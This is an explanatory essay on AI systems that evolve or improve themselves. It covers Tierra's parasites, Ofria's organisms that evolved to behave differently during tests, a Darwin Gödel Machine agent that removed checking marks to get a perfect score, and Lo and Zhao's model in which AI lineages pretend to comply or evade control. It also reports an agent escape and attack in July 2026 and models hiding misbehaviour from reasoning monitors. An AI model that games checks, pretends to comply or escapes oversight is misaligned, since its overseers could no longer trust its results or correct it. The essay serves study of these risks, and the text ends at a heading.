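| Variation | Developers make or supervise the changes | Systems rewrite, retrain or merge themselves unsupervised |
| Selection | Human tests and purchases decide which versions continue | Variants spread because they obtain resources or evade removal |
| Access to the outside world | People limit the tools and accounts that systems can use | Systems gain new access without permission |

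Selection is the most important of these for telling the scenarios apart. A system that rewrites its own code is still in a breeder scenario if people decide which versions survive. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think the Darwin Gödel Machine, a program that produces modified versions of itself, is a step towards an ecosystem. Boudry points out that its versions succeed or fail mainly by their scores on programming tests that people chose. Stronger evidence of an ecosystem would be a population of AI systems that persisted despite efforts to remove it, where each clean-up caught a smaller share because the survivors had inherited ways to evade it.

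An escape does not provide that evidence. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face's systems. A commenter under Boudry's *What Does AI Want?* cites the incident as proof that the boundary between domesticated and feral AI can collapse. The agents did act outside human control, but METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that they seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the evaluation scored them. For the agents to start evolving on their own, some would have had to survive the clean-up and leave copies that inherited whatever had helped them survive.

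## Programs that evolved in the laboratory

Lions, dogs and pests are only analogies for software, but since about 1990 researchers have also let actual programs copy themselves, vary and compete inside closed experiments. In some, the programs varied through random errors and nobody chose which ones survived. In most of the recent experiments, language models write the changes and researchers score the results.

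### Tierra

The biologist Thomas Ray described one of the best-known of these worlds, Tierra, in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991). He wrote a single program, 80 instructions long, that only copied itself. He put it in a memory with room for 60,000 instructions, and the system gave each program a short turn on the processor. Once the memory was about 80% full, a routine called the "reaper" began deleting programs, mainly old ones and those that made many errors. The system also randomly flipped bits during copying, often enough to alter roughly 3 to 8% of the first program's copies.

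Ray set no target for the programs to reach. Parasites still appeared, typically within the first few million instructions, which took less than an hour on his development laptop. Each program located the parts of its code by searching for short patterns that marked where they began and ended. In one case, a single flipped bit changed the mark for the start of the copying routine into the mark for the end of the program, so the mutant measured its length as 45 instructions and copied only those to its offspring, leaving out the copying routine.

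Its offspring could not reproduce alone. But programs in Tierra could run but not overwrite one another's code, so the offspring used the copying routine of any neighbour that was close enough. They also had little more than half as much code to copy, which made them strong competitors.

Some programs of 79 instructions then evolved resistance, and a parasite of 51 instructions evolved that could overcome it. Hyper-parasites appeared later. When a parasite used a hyper-parasite's copying routine, the routine never returned control, so the parasite's processor time went into copying the hyper-parasite. This drove the parasites extinct. Programs that could copy themselves only in groups evolved next, and cheats invaded the groups.

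Müller, Steels and Szathmáry discuss Tierra in their paper on evolvable AI. According to The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, they hold that selfish behaviour is the default when replicators evolve in an ecosystem. Tierra shows that exploitation can arise without anyone designing it and without any program having an aim. But its programs could not get processor time by being useful to Ray, as an AI product can by being useful to a customer. The experiment is therefore much better evidence about the ecosystem scenario than about the breeder scenario.

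Ray's rules still influenced what evolved. If every program gets the same number of steps per turn, short programs reproduce faster. Giving longer programs more steps per turn can cancel or reverse that advantage. The Daily Telegraph (1993) reported that one community had "evolved into a corner" and produced a program of just 22 instructions.

Ray also warned that programs evolving in the machine code of real computers might become viruses or worms that were hard to eradicate because they kept changing. He therefore ran his programs only on a virtual computer, and they could not run outside it. Real machine code was also poorly suited to evolution, since almost any random change stops a program from working, so Ray had to design a new language that could tolerate mutations.

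### The organisms that passed the test

In a later experiment, a researcher tried to stop one trait from evolving and failed. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) includes this account among 32 first-hand reports of evolving programs that surprised their researchers.

Charles Ofria wanted to know how digital organisms adapt to high mutation rates. Performing certain tasks made his organisms run faster, and so copy themselves faster, and he wanted to exclude this effect. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system paused and measured the mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment. It deleted any mutant that copied itself faster than its parent.

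Copying speeds stayed level for a while and then began to rise. Ofria found that the test environment always supplied the same inputs, and that some organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received them. These organisms passed the test and then copied themselves quickly outside it.

Ofria wanted to remove organisms that copied themselves quickly, but his filter could remove only those that did so during the test. It deleted mutants that copied faster both during the test and outside it. Mutants that copied no faster in either setting survived, but they had no advantage and did not spread. Mutants that copied faster only outside the test survived and spread. The filter therefore favoured organisms that behaved differently during the test, although none of them understood what a test was.

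Ofria next gave the test the same random mix of inputs as the main environment. This helped, but organisms then evolved that performed the tasks only some of the time. A mutant that performed a task half the time had an even chance of looking slow in the test. If the survivors left 10% more copies per generation than their rivals, they would make up for losing half their number in a little over seven generations. Descendants without new mutations would not be tested again.

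Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying speeds along each line of descent while the experiment ran and deleting any organism that would otherwise have copied itself faster than its ancestors. He could do this because copying speed is easy to measure and he had access to every organism at all times. Developers who want to remove dishonesty from an AI system cannot measure it directly, so they rely more on tests.

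Many other accounts in the collection involve a fitness function, an automatic score that determines which programs reproduce. Researchers who use one act as breeders. One system, GenProg, repaired faulty software by evolving changes to it. When it was used to repair a sorting program, the score depended on whether the output list was in order. GenProg evolved a version that always returned an empty list, which counted as sorted because it had no elements out of order. In a student tournament of five-in-a-row noughts and crosses on an unlimited board, an evolved player won many games by choosing a square extremely far away. The opposing programs crashed because they ran out of memory trying to represent the enlarged board.

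The GenProg researchers eventually got working repairs by correcting the score or forbidding certain behaviour. Lehman and colleagues think the field's most common surprise is probably that researchers select for something other than what they intended. We can't tell from their collection how often this happens, because they asked for surprises and chose the accounts from 90 submissions.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

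Language models can replace random mutation with changes meant to help. The Gödel machine is a theoretical program that would rewrite itself only after proving that the change was beneficial. Such proofs are impossible in practice for nearly all changes, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced proof with testing.

Their system evolves coding agents. A coding agent consists of a language model and an ordinary program around it, the scaffold, which gives the model its instructions, lets it open files and run commands, and decides how many attempts it makes. Only the scaffold evolves. Each round has four steps:

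1. **Choosing a parent.** The system keeps an archive of agents, which starts with just one. It picks a parent from the archive at random, favouring agents that score well and have few working offspring.
2. **Self-modification.** A separate language model reads the record of a task that the parent failed and proposes one general improvement. The parent then edits its own code to add it.
3. **Testing.** The new agent tries 10 programming tasks and, if it can still edit code, about 50 more. On one of the two benchmarks, the strongest agents go on to 200.
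4. **Archiving.** A new agent that runs and can still edit code joins the archive. The system discards the others.

For an agent that solves a share *a* of its tasks and has *n* working offspring, the chance of becoming a parent is proportional to

1 / (1 + e^(−10(*a* − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + *n*).

An agent that solves half of its tasks has a weight of 0.5 if it has no offspring and 0.1 if it has four. An agent that solves a fifth of its tasks and has no offspring has a weight of about 0.05, so the system will sometimes choose it. This is useful because a poor agent can have excellent descendants. The ancestors of the best agent on one benchmark included two that scored lower than their parents.

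Over 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from software projects. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The evolved agents could replace part of a file without rewriting all of it, and they made several attempts at a task and chose the best. When the original agent made every modification, so that improved agents could not use their new skills to modify others, the best score on SWE-bench was 39%. When each new agent replaced the last, with no archive, the best score was 23%.

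About half of the agents that the system produced could still edit code, whereas Ray observed that random changes almost always break real programs. Language models have removed much of that obstacle, and people no longer need to invent a special language before evolving software.

The improvements did not all carry over to other models. On SWE-bench, the original scaffold solved 19% of tasks with a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the evolved one solved 59.5%. On Polyglot, the evolved scaffold raised the same model's score only from 35.6% to 36.8%. Zhang and colleagues take both results as evidence that the improvements generalise, but the Polyglot gain of about one percentage point is weak support.

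They ran the agents in isolated environments with strict time limits, and recorded every change so that they could trace and reverse it. They reported no sign of harmful behaviour in the agents, but in a separate experiment they found an agent that had raised its score without doing what the score was meant to measure.

In that experiment, the researchers tried to correct a fault in the language model, which sometimes claimed to have run a tool and invented the results. They scored agents with an automatic check that relied on special marks in the agents' activity records. One agent reduced the fault and scored 1.67 out of 2. Another scored a perfect 2 after only two modifications, but it had removed the marks, against instructions, so the check could no longer detect the fault.

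As in Ofria's experiment, the score rewarded agents for showing no sign of the problem. The agent may not have been trying to deceive anyone, since it could not see the checking code and had replaced the marks with a different kind of record. However, Zhang and colleagues found that agents gamed the score more often when they could see the code that checked them.

### Later systems

People wrote the Darwin Gödel Machine's procedure for choosing what to improve, and its agents could not change that procedure. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let agents rewrite it along with the rest of their code. After 100 rounds, the typical score for predicting whether a conference had accepted a research paper rose from 0 to 0.71, and the typical score for designing rewards to train a simulated four-legged robot rose from 0.060 to 0.372. With the procedure fixed, the scores were 0 and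 0.213.

The first starting score exaggerates the improvement, because the original agent got zero by failing to give its answers in the required format. The procedures the agents evolved on these tasks also produced better agents for a new task, marking solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems, which is stronger evidence that they had become better at making improvements. On Polyglot, however, the system made about the same gains as the original Darwin Gödel Machine. According to the paper, its results do not establish that the improvement speeds itself up or continues without limit.

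*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave agents better evidence for deciding what to change. An agent can compare its own attempts at different tasks, or study how an agent from another lineage tackled a task that the first agent failed. Useful techniques can therefore pass between lineages.

With the same small open model throughout, 24 modifications raised the score on 60 Polyglot tasks from 50.8% to 93.2%. An earlier method, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which favours agents whose descendants do well, reached 77.9% with the same number of modifications and tests. On 60 SWE-bench Verified tasks, the new method raised the score from 68.3% to 78.3%. The scaffold that evolved on Polyglot also raised the score on the harder SWE-bench Pro, but only from 16.7% to 26.7%. Liu and colleagues could do only a few independent runs, so luck may account for some of the difference between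 the methods. They warn that a faulty or malicious change can persist in an agent's descendants, and they ran their agents without network access.

Some systems described as self-evolving do not involve selection. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) explains that Live-SWE-agent makes and alters its own tools while it works. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) reports that this raised its score on SWE-bench Verified from 70.6% to 75.4%. One agent improving its tools is redesign, because no population of variants competes.

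In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) used language models to evolve programs for Core War, a game in which programs share a memory and try to make one another crash. Each new program evolved against all the earlier ones, so the opponents kept changing under fixed rules.

### What stayed fixed

The experiments differ in what could evolve and in who decided what counted as success:

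| Experiment | What offspring inherited | What varied | Who set the measure of success | Could the result persist outside the test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tierra | A program's instructions | Random changes to instructions, and the rearrangements they led to | Nobody set a score, but Ray set the rules for memory and processor time | No; the programs ran only on a virtual computer |
| Ofria's organisms | A program's instructions | Random mutations | Competition to copy, plus Ofria's filter | The evasion worked in the main environment, but the organisms still needed Ofria's software |
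| Darwin Gödel Machine | The scaffold's code | Edits by agents to their own code | Researchers, through benchmarks | Yes, as code that people could run with other models |
| Hyperagents | The scaffold's code, including the procedure for improving it | Edits to any part of that code | Researchers, through scores on chosen tasks | Yes, as code that people could reuse on other tasks |
| Mendel Gödel Machine | The scaffold's code | Edits, some drawing on other lineages | Researchers, through benchmarks | Yes, as code that people could run with other models |
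| Digital Red Queen | A Core War program's code | Changes by a language model | Researchers, through the game's rules | Only on a machine that runs Core War |

In the three systems that evolve scaffolds, the language model's weights never changed. A better scaffold can help a model use more of its abilities, but it can't teach the model the way further training does. Zhang and colleagues accept that the underlying model limits the Darwin Gödel Machine, and note that newer models need simpler scaffolds on current coding tests. They imagine agents that rewrite their own training programs, but did not attempt this because training is expensive. Laboratories' use of AI to develop new models differs because it can change the weights.

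Researchers also supplied the hardware, decided how long to run each experiment and could end it at any time. None of these programs obtained its own resources. Tierra's programs competed for processor time, but Ray's system allocated all of it. The coding agents used models and computers that people paid for, and a single SWE-bench run of the Darwin Gödel Machine took about two weeks.

### Why evolving software stalls

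Ray believed that Tierra had achieved open-ended evolution, which *TerraLingua* (2026) describes as the continued production of new and increasingly complex things without settling into equilibrium. Later researchers disagreed. *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution* reports that Tierra and Avida, a later system that rewarded programs for performing logic tasks, produce great diversity at first but "ultimately peter out". *Self-Organizing Intelligent Matter* (2021) agrees about Tierra and says that researchers have been looking for a truly open-ended system ever since. *Case Study of Novelty, Complexity, and Adaptation in a Multicellular System* (2024) says this difficulty suggests that scientists are missing something important about how natural evolution works.

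One possible reason is a compromise in the design of these worlds. In Core War, programs could overwrite one another freely, and evolution did not last long. Tierra and Avida protected each program's memory, which let evolution continue much longer. But *Requirements for Open-Ended Evolution in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2015) points out that this protection also isolated the programs, which limited how they could interact. In nature, organisms constantly create opportunities and dangers for one another.

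Stalling is also hard to measure. *TerraLingua* notes that most definitions require researchers to say in advance what they will count, but that an open-ended system would produce kinds of novelty they had not anticipated. Researchers might therefore miss some of it.

Language models have not yet clearly solved the problem. A benchmark score cannot rise above 100%, so a coding agent that reaches 93% has little left to gain from the test that guides its evolution. Nobody knows whether the Darwin Gödel Machine would have kept improving if it had run longer. In *Digital Red Queen*, where the opponents kept changing, separate runs converged on similar behaviour.

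This record counts against the idea that software will keep getting more capable once it starts to evolve. It is less reassuring about control, because a program does not need endless novelty to get past a particular safeguard. Ofria's organisms were far simpler than any language model, and they evaded two versions of his test before he found a method that worked.

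## A mathematical model of humans and AI evolving together

Every program in those laboratory experiments depended on people for hardware and electricity. Butler had conjectured that machines that depended on people would treat them kindly. Lo and Zhao, of MIT's Laboratory for Financial Engineering, examine this idea with a mathematical model in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, a draft dated 18 November 2026. They conclude that dependence alone does not favour helpful AI. People must also give more help to the systems that help them, and even then the helpfulness may fade or be too slight for humanity to survive. They did not fit the model to data, so it shows what follows from its assumptions and is not a forecast.

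### Helpfulness as insurance

The model describes a population of AI instances. An instance is the fixed amount of computing power needed to run one copy of a standard model. A lineage is a group of instances that share an inherited way of behaving, such as the copies of one model family. An AI generation is one cycle of training and deployment, and one human generation spans 25 to 120 of these cycles.

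An aligned instance uses some of its resources to provide a service to people, such as public health work, while a self-directed instance uses all of its resources to copy itself. "Aligned" therefore has a narrower meaning here than usual, because it describes what an instance does regardless of what it may be trying to achieve.

Helping people can be a poor way for an AI lineage to spread. If aligned instances make people richer, and people then build more data centres, self-directed instances can run in them too. Rivals therefore benefit without putting any effort into helping. Selection favours helping only if some of the benefit goes specifically to the instances that helped.

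Lo and Zhao find such a benefit after a shared failure. Copies of a model have the same weights and often run on the same infrastructure, so a flaw, a power shortage or a coordinated shutdown can hit all of them at once. People then decide which systems to restore. If they prefer the ones that have helped them, a lineage that gives up some growth in normal times to help people recovers better after a disaster.

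Each instance in a lineage takes the aligned action with the same inherited probability *f*, so in a large lineage a share *f* of the instances is aligned. Over many generations, selection favours the value of *f* with the highest expected logarithm of growth:

*p* × ln(growth after a shock) + (1 − *p*) × ln(growth in normal times),

where *p* is the chance of a shock in any one generation, and growth is the average number of copies that an instance leaves.

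The logarithm is there because growth multiplies from one generation to the next. A lineage that doubles in one generation and falls to a tenth in the next ends up at 0.2 times its original size, even though the average of 2 and 0.1 is greater than 1. In their companion paper on redesign, Lo and Zhao relate this kind of growth to the Kelly criterion, a rule for sizing bets that John Kelly published in 1956. Biologists call the corresponding strategy bet hedging. The seeds of some desert plants, for example, do not all germinate in the same year, so a single drought cannot kill all of a plant's offspring.

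### A worked example

The following illustration puts invented numbers into the equations.

| | Normal times (90% of generations) | After a shock (10%) |
|---|---|---|
| Copies left by an aligned instance | 1.5 | 1 |
| Copies left by a self-directed instance | 2 | 0.1 |

After a shock, any instance can recover to 0.1 copies unaided, which means that about one in ten survives. People add another 0.9 for each aligned instance and nothing for the others. A lineage with an aligned share *f* therefore grows by a factor of 2 − 0.5*f* in normal times and 0.1 + 0.9*f* after a shock, and its expected log growth is

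0.9 ln(2 − 0.5*f*) + 0.1 ln(0.1 + 0.9*f*).

At the maximum, a small increase in *f* costs as much in normal times as it gains after shocks:

0.45 / (2 − 0.5*f*) = 0.09 / (0.1 + 0.9*f*).

Solving this gives *f* = 0.3. The best lineage has 30% of its instances helping people and 70% copying themselves.

| Aligned share | Average copies per generation | Expected log growth | Size after nine normal generations and one shock, starting from 1 |
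|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.81 | 0.394 | 51 |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 0.454 | 94 |
| 1 | 1.45 | 0.365 | 38 |

The fully self-directed lineage leaves the most copies on average, but each shock destroys 90% of it. The fully aligned lineage never shrinks, but it gives up more growth than it needs to for protection against shocks. Lineages that happen to have about 30% aligned instances outgrow the rest.

The result depends on how badly a self-directed instance needs help. If it could recover to more than about 0.31 copies unaided, while an aligned instance still recovered to 1, the best aligned share would be zero. (If people went on adding 0.9 copies to whatever an aligned instance could manage by itself, the cut-off would be 0.4.)

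### How accurate people have to be

So far people have restored aligned instances and only those. Lo and Zhao let them make mistakes. People restore an aligned instance with probability *s* and a self-directed one with probability 1 − *s*. If people do nothing for AI systems except restore them, the best aligned share is

*f* = *p*/*c* − (1 − *p*) × (1 − *s* + *a*) / (2*s* − 1),

where *c* is the fraction of normal copying that an aligned instance gives up, and *a* is a system's ability to restore itself divided by people's ability to restore it. If the formula gives a negative number, the best share is zero, and if it gives more than 1, the best share is 1. In the example, *c* is 0.25 and *a* is 0.1/0.9, so *f* = 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3.

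Under the formula, even occasional mistakes greatly reduce the best aligned share. If people in the example direct their help correctly 90% of the time, the share falls from 0.3 to about 0.16. At about 82% it reaches zero, although people are still right far more often than they would be by chance. Self-directed instances then get so much help by mistake that helping people no longer brings a net benefit.

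Perfect accuracy is not enough either if AI systems can repair themselves. The best share is zero whenever

*a* ≥ *p* / ((1 − *p*)*c*).

Lo and Zhao give a case in which shocks strike in 2% of generations and helping reduces normal copying by 10%. Selection then no longer favours any aligned behaviour once systems are about a fifth as good at restoring themselves as people are. The incentive therefore disappears well before the systems become independent of people.

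The aligned share also cannot exceed *p*/*c*. Making data centres more reliable reduces *p*, and with it the value of the insurance, because the failures that inconvenience users also make it advantageous for AI lineages to stay on good terms with them.

People can avoid relying on disasters by rewarding helpful systems in normal times as well. Suppose they give each system they favour extra resources worth a fraction *B* of its normal copying. Every instance in the best lineage is aligned if

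(2*s* − 1) × *B* ≥ *c*.

This resembles Hamilton's rule for kin selection, with accuracy in place of relatedness. In the example, a bonus of 25% would be enough if people never made mistakes, but it would have to be about 31% if they were right 90% of the time. Ordinary commerce already works somewhat like this, because customers keep paying for systems that serve them well. The insurance mechanism matters most where these payments don't cover the cost of good behaviour.

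### How AI could outgrow the need for help

A lineage could protect itself against shocks without helping people, for instance by keeping spare copies and backup power. In the worked example, an aligned instance gives up a quarter of its normal copying and gains 0.9 copies after a shock, or 3.6 for each unit it gives up. Selection would favour helping people if backups returned less than 3.6 per unit, and would favour backups and no help at all if they returned more. A small improvement in technology could therefore change the best aligned share abruptly, without a long decline that might warn people.

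The same thing can happen without any new technology if human help is scarce. Suppose people can restore only a fixed number of copies after each shock, however many AI systems there are. If the AI population in the example doubles, each aligned instance gets half as much help, and the best share falls from 0.3 to 0.2. If the population quadruples, the best share is zero.

Whether this loss is permanent depends on whether AI can keep growing without human help. The example lineage can, because its expected log growth is still 0.394 when none of its instances are aligned. Shocks keep shrinking lineages that cannot, and aligned behaviour may return while those lineages have few instances.

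Not all help is scarce in this way. Once engineers have written a software patch, they can repair a million copies with little more effort than repairing one. Dilution is a more serious problem when recovery requires new chips, electricity or individual attention.

### Who will do the checking

Checking which AI systems deserve help takes time and money. Lo and Zhao compare people who check with people who help AI systems at random. In the worked example, about 65% of people would have to check perfectly before selection favoured any aligned behaviour.

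If everyone benefits equally from well-behaved AI, people who check AI's behavior are always slightly worse off than those who don't. Checking is then a public good, and in the model it gradually disappears, even if nearly everyone does it at first. As checking becomes rarer, AI systems have less reason to help people.

Checking can survive if those who do it keep some of the benefit for themselves, as a hospital might if it tested its own diagnostic software. But enough people have to check, because otherwise AI behaves too badly for checking to be worthwhile, and even fewer people do it. Once enough people check, more checking leads to better behaviour, which makes checking still more worthwhile.

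The model makes this problem look harder to solve than it is, because people in it pass on their habits only to their descendants. Real companies can copy a successful practice within months, and governments can tax everyone to pay for inspections, as they do for food safety. Lo and Zhao acknowledge that they leave out such institutions. The incentive is still realistic, because when one firm pays for careful testing, its competitors may benefit from a safer market without sharing the cost.

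### Why some alignment may be too little

Selection favours whatever aligned share is best for AI lineages, and people may need more. Lo and Zhao write the growth rate of the human population as

growth without AI + influence of AI × (*f* × benefit − (1 − *f*) × harm).

The benefit comes from aligned instances and the harm from self-directed ones. The influence of AI rises as AI systems become more numerous relative to people. If it can rise without limit, people survive in the long run only if

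*f* > harm / (harm + benefit).

If a self-directed instance does as much harm as an aligned one does good, more than half of all instances must be aligned for the good to outweigh the harm. Selection in the worked example favours only 30%, so people would die out even though evolution favoured helpful AI. A 30% share would be enough only if an aligned instance did more than 2.3 times as much good as a self-directed one did harm.

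Luck can also decide the outcome. In one set of simulations, a larger human population was better at restoring AI systems, which raised the best aligned share and helped people. In one run, five shocks struck during the first human generation. They slowed the growth of AI, the human population rose, and by the fourth human generation enough instances were aligned for it to keep growing. Another run had the same starting point but only one early shock. AI multiplied before people could build up their capacity to restore it, and the human population declined towards zero. The aligned share reached the safe level within ten human generations in 52% of 1,000 runs.

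The model best supports Butler's conjecture when AI cannot restore itself at all. If people decline, they restore fewer systems, so each shock destroys more of the AI population. AI's influence then shrinks, and human numbers do not fall to zero. Lo and Zhao simulate one such case in which people recover, AI multiplies again and the cycle can restart. This is only limited reassurance, because their equations allow the human population to recover even from a fraction of a person, whereas a few scattered survivors might not recover.

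### Penalties and pretence

People can test AI systems without waiting for shocks, and reduce the copying of those that fail, for example by withholding computing power. Lo and Zhao consider how four kinds of system would fare. The first copies itself and ignores the rules. The second genuinely complies, which reduces its copying by 10%. The third looks compliant but remains self-directed, which reduces its copying by 15%. The fourth spreads through channels that people do not control, which reduces its copying by 20%. The tests misjudge the first two kinds 10% of the time.

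The table gives the number of copies each would leave, as a fraction of what a self-directed system would leave without penalties.

| Copies lost by a system that fails | Openly self-directed | Compliant | Pretends to comply | Evades control | Which spreads fastest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.910 | 0.891 | 0.850 | 0.800 | Openly self-directed |
| 30% | 0.730 | 0.873 | 0.850 | 0.800 | Compliant |
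| 90% | 0.190 | 0.819 | 0.850 | 0.800 | Pretends to comply |

A weak penalty slows a system's spread less than obeying the rules does. A very strong one hurts compliant systems too, because one in ten of them fails by mistake. At a penalty of 90%, compliant systems leave 0.9 × (1 − 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.819, which is less than the pretenders leave. With these numbers, genuine compliance spreads fastest only when the penalty is between about 12% and 56%.

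More accurate testing is another remedy besides softer penalties. If the testers halved their error rate to 5%, compliant systems would do better than pretenders at any penalty. The upper limit on the penalty also depends on the assumption that pretenders never fail a test. If they failed 10% of the time, as compliant systems do, they would leave about 0.774 under the 90% penalty and again do worse than compliant systems. Harsh penalties are therefore most dangerous when compliant systems fail the tests more often than pretenders do. Ofria's filter similarly let through organisms that behaved differently during the test.

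Language models provide some evidence that this can happen in practice. Lo and Zhao cite *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025), in which researchers penalised models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models learned to hide it and kept misbehaving.

Penalties also work only if people can reach the systems they want to punish. In Harvard Magazine's *Treat AI Like a New Species, Harvard Scientist Says*, Joshua Joseph of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center says that to shut off a rogue AI agent, someone must trace the harm to it, find the hardware it runs on and the person responsible, and have the means to force a shutdown. An agent in a foreign data centre, for example, may be beyond the reach of American law.

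People must also be able to manage without the systems they penalise. Suppose that staying independent of AI reduces a person's reproduction by 30%, but that AI fails badly in one human generation in ten, and only independent people have children in that generation. Selection in the model then favours a population that is one-third independent (0.1/0.3). If a fully independent population could impose a penalty of 50%, this one could impose only about 17%, which is too little to deter self-directed behaviour if compliance carries a 20% disadvantage. More reliable AI would weaken the penalty further, because people would have less reason to stay independent.

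### After control ends

If people control AI systems and later lose or give up that control, aligned behaviour can decline because self-directed lineages start growing faster, even if no individual system changes. In an example from Lo and Zhao, people help AI systems indiscriminately, helping people reduces a system's normal copying by 5%, shocks are rare, and 50 AI generations fit into one human generation. The ratio of fully aligned to fully self-directed instances is then multiplied by about 0.95^50 ≈ 0.077 in each human generation.

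Suppose 99% of instances are aligned when control ends. After one human generation about 88% are still aligned, after two about 37%, and after three about 4%. Most of the change happens after the first generation, or more than 25 years after people give up control.

Alignment erodes more slowly if people still favour aligned systems to some extent. In another set of simulations, at least 87% of behaviour was aligned on average during the first human generation after control ended, although selection favoured long-run shares of only 20 to 48%. Aligned behaviour typically took 12 to 45 human generations, or at least three centuries, to fall close to those levels. Good behaviour soon after control ends is therefore weak evidence that it will last.

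If no self-directed lineages remained when control ended, selection could not spread them until new ones appeared. Careful control could therefore delay their spread, as long as new training runs or modifications did not produce any.

### Whether the assumptions hold

In the main model, a lineage passes on its aligned share unchanged. Real developers can redesign their systems, and Lo and Zhao found in their companion paper that this can be much faster than selection. An industry that releases new versions every few months is therefore unlikely to change through centuries of gradual selection. The thresholds may still matter, because developers who judge success by growth would push their systems towards the same aligned share, but sooner. Developers who judged success by something else, or who had to meet a legal standard, might choose a different share.

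Another assumption is that copies of a model act independently, so that some help people while others do not. Copies with identical weights can still act differently because they receive different instructions and their output is partly random. But if all the copies acted alike in each generation, the lineage could no longer spread its risk. In the worked example, it would grow at a rate of 0.394 with no aligned instances and 0.365 with only aligned ones, so selection would favour lineages with none. Real behaviour may fall between these two cases. The copies did not all act alike in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, in which about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents took part.

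The size of the human population is a crude measure of harm. Mountain gorillas have become more numerous under human protection without regaining any control over their future. The human population can also shrink without anyone being harmed, if people choose to have fewer children. Lo and Zhao assume that the population would grow if there were no AI, but the United Nations projected in 2024 that it would peak in the 2080s and then decline.

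Important harms may not affect births or deaths. *Human-AI Coevolution (Abstract Reprint)* uses "coevolution" for a feedback loop in which people's choices provide training data for AI, and AI then influences what people want. Recommendation systems could greatly change a society's tastes and politics through this loop while its population stayed the same size. The population model does capture harm that accumulates as self-directed systems multiply, which a search for single disasters would miss. Joseph similarly expects that harm may come from swarms of agents that each pose little risk but do damage together over time.

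Lo and Zhao acknowledge several of these limitations, including coordinated behaviour, the simplified treatment of people, and the assumption in much of the analysis that AI adjusts at once to the best aligned share. They also leave out systems that reason about their own survival. Such a system might behave well because it expects people to reward it, or try to influence the people who decide which systems to restore. The paper is still a draft, and Lo and Zhao disclose that they reviewed and used derivations from ChatGPT and Claude for several results.

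Nobody has the data to say where the real world lies relative to the thresholds. Lo and Zhao know of no record of failures like those in the model, so they cannot estimate *p*. Instead, they drew 400,000 random combinations of values from ranges they considered illustrative, assuming that AI could not restore itself and that its influence could grow without limit. Selection favoured enough aligned behaviour for human survival in only 2.4% of the combinations. Different ranges give very different answers, so this is not an estimate of the chance of survival. When people also gave the systems they favoured a 20% bonus in normal times, the share rose to 36.4%.

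## AI systems that help build their successors

Developers can redesign AI systems much faster than selection would change them, and they now use AI to do part of the work. In what researchers call recursive self-improvement, AI systems help to build more capable successors, which then do that work better. If each system also does it faster than the last, machines could outpace people whatever selection favours. No single program has to rewrite itself. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that the loop can run through AI agents, human researchers, automated tests and data centres, provided that the improvements from one cycle add to the capacity for the next.

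### Good and Vinge

The British mathematician Irving John Good, who had worked with Turing as a codebreaker in the Second World War, gave the classic argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). It has four steps:

1. People can build an "ultraintelligent" machine, which far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
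3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.

Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine in the twentieth century. Nobody did, but his argument doesn't depend on the date. Its weak step is the last one, because a machine that can design a better machine might need ten years to do it, the improvement might be small, and the next improvement might be harder to find.

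Good added that the machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. This is a demanding condition, because people would have to judge advice from a machine far better than they were at everything relevant.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, presented his version at a symposium sponsored by NASA. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. His premises were roughly these:

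1. Computer hardware has improved steadily for decades and will go on improving until it makes superhuman intelligence possible, whether in AI, in networks or in people linked closely to computers.
2. If people can build machines as intelligent as themselves, more intelligent ones will follow shortly afterwards.
3. Greater intelligence speeds up progress, including progress in creating still greater intelligence, so each step takes less time than the one before.

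Vinge concluded that the change would rival the rise of human life on Earth. He thought competition made it unavoidable, but that people could still influence how it began.

Vinge compared the change with the evolutionary past. Animals often adapt no faster than natural selection, which tests each variant in the world, whereas humans can imagine the results of an action before trying it. This explains well why redesign is faster than selection, but not why each redesign should be faster than the last. AI researchers also still have to train models to find out whether their ideas work.

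### What the argument turns on

Suppose that AI ability first doubles in 12 months, and that each later doubling takes *r* times as long as the one before. Then *n* doublings take

12 × (1 − *r*^*n*) / (1 − *r*) months.

If *r* is 0.7, the doublings take 12, 8.4, 5.9, 4.1 months and so on. Their total stays below 12 / 0.3 = 40 months, however many there are. If *r* is 1.2, they take 12, 14.4, 17.3 months and so on, and progress slows but never stops.

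| Length of each doubling | Time for 5 doublings | Time for 10 | Time for 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 times the last | 2.8 years | 3.2 years | 3.3 years |
| Same as the last | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years |
| 1.2 times the last | 7.4 years | 26 years | 187 years |

No real process could follow the first row for long, because the twentieth doubling would take about ten hours and training a large model takes weeks. The ratio would have to rise at some point, but ability might double many times before then, and five doublings would multiply it by 32.

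AI assistance could also speed up progress just once. If the doubling time fell from one year to six months and then stayed there, ten doublings would take five years instead of ten. Progress would be very fast but would not explode, so evidence that AI speeds up research is not by itself evidence that the ratio is below one.

### What sets the ratio

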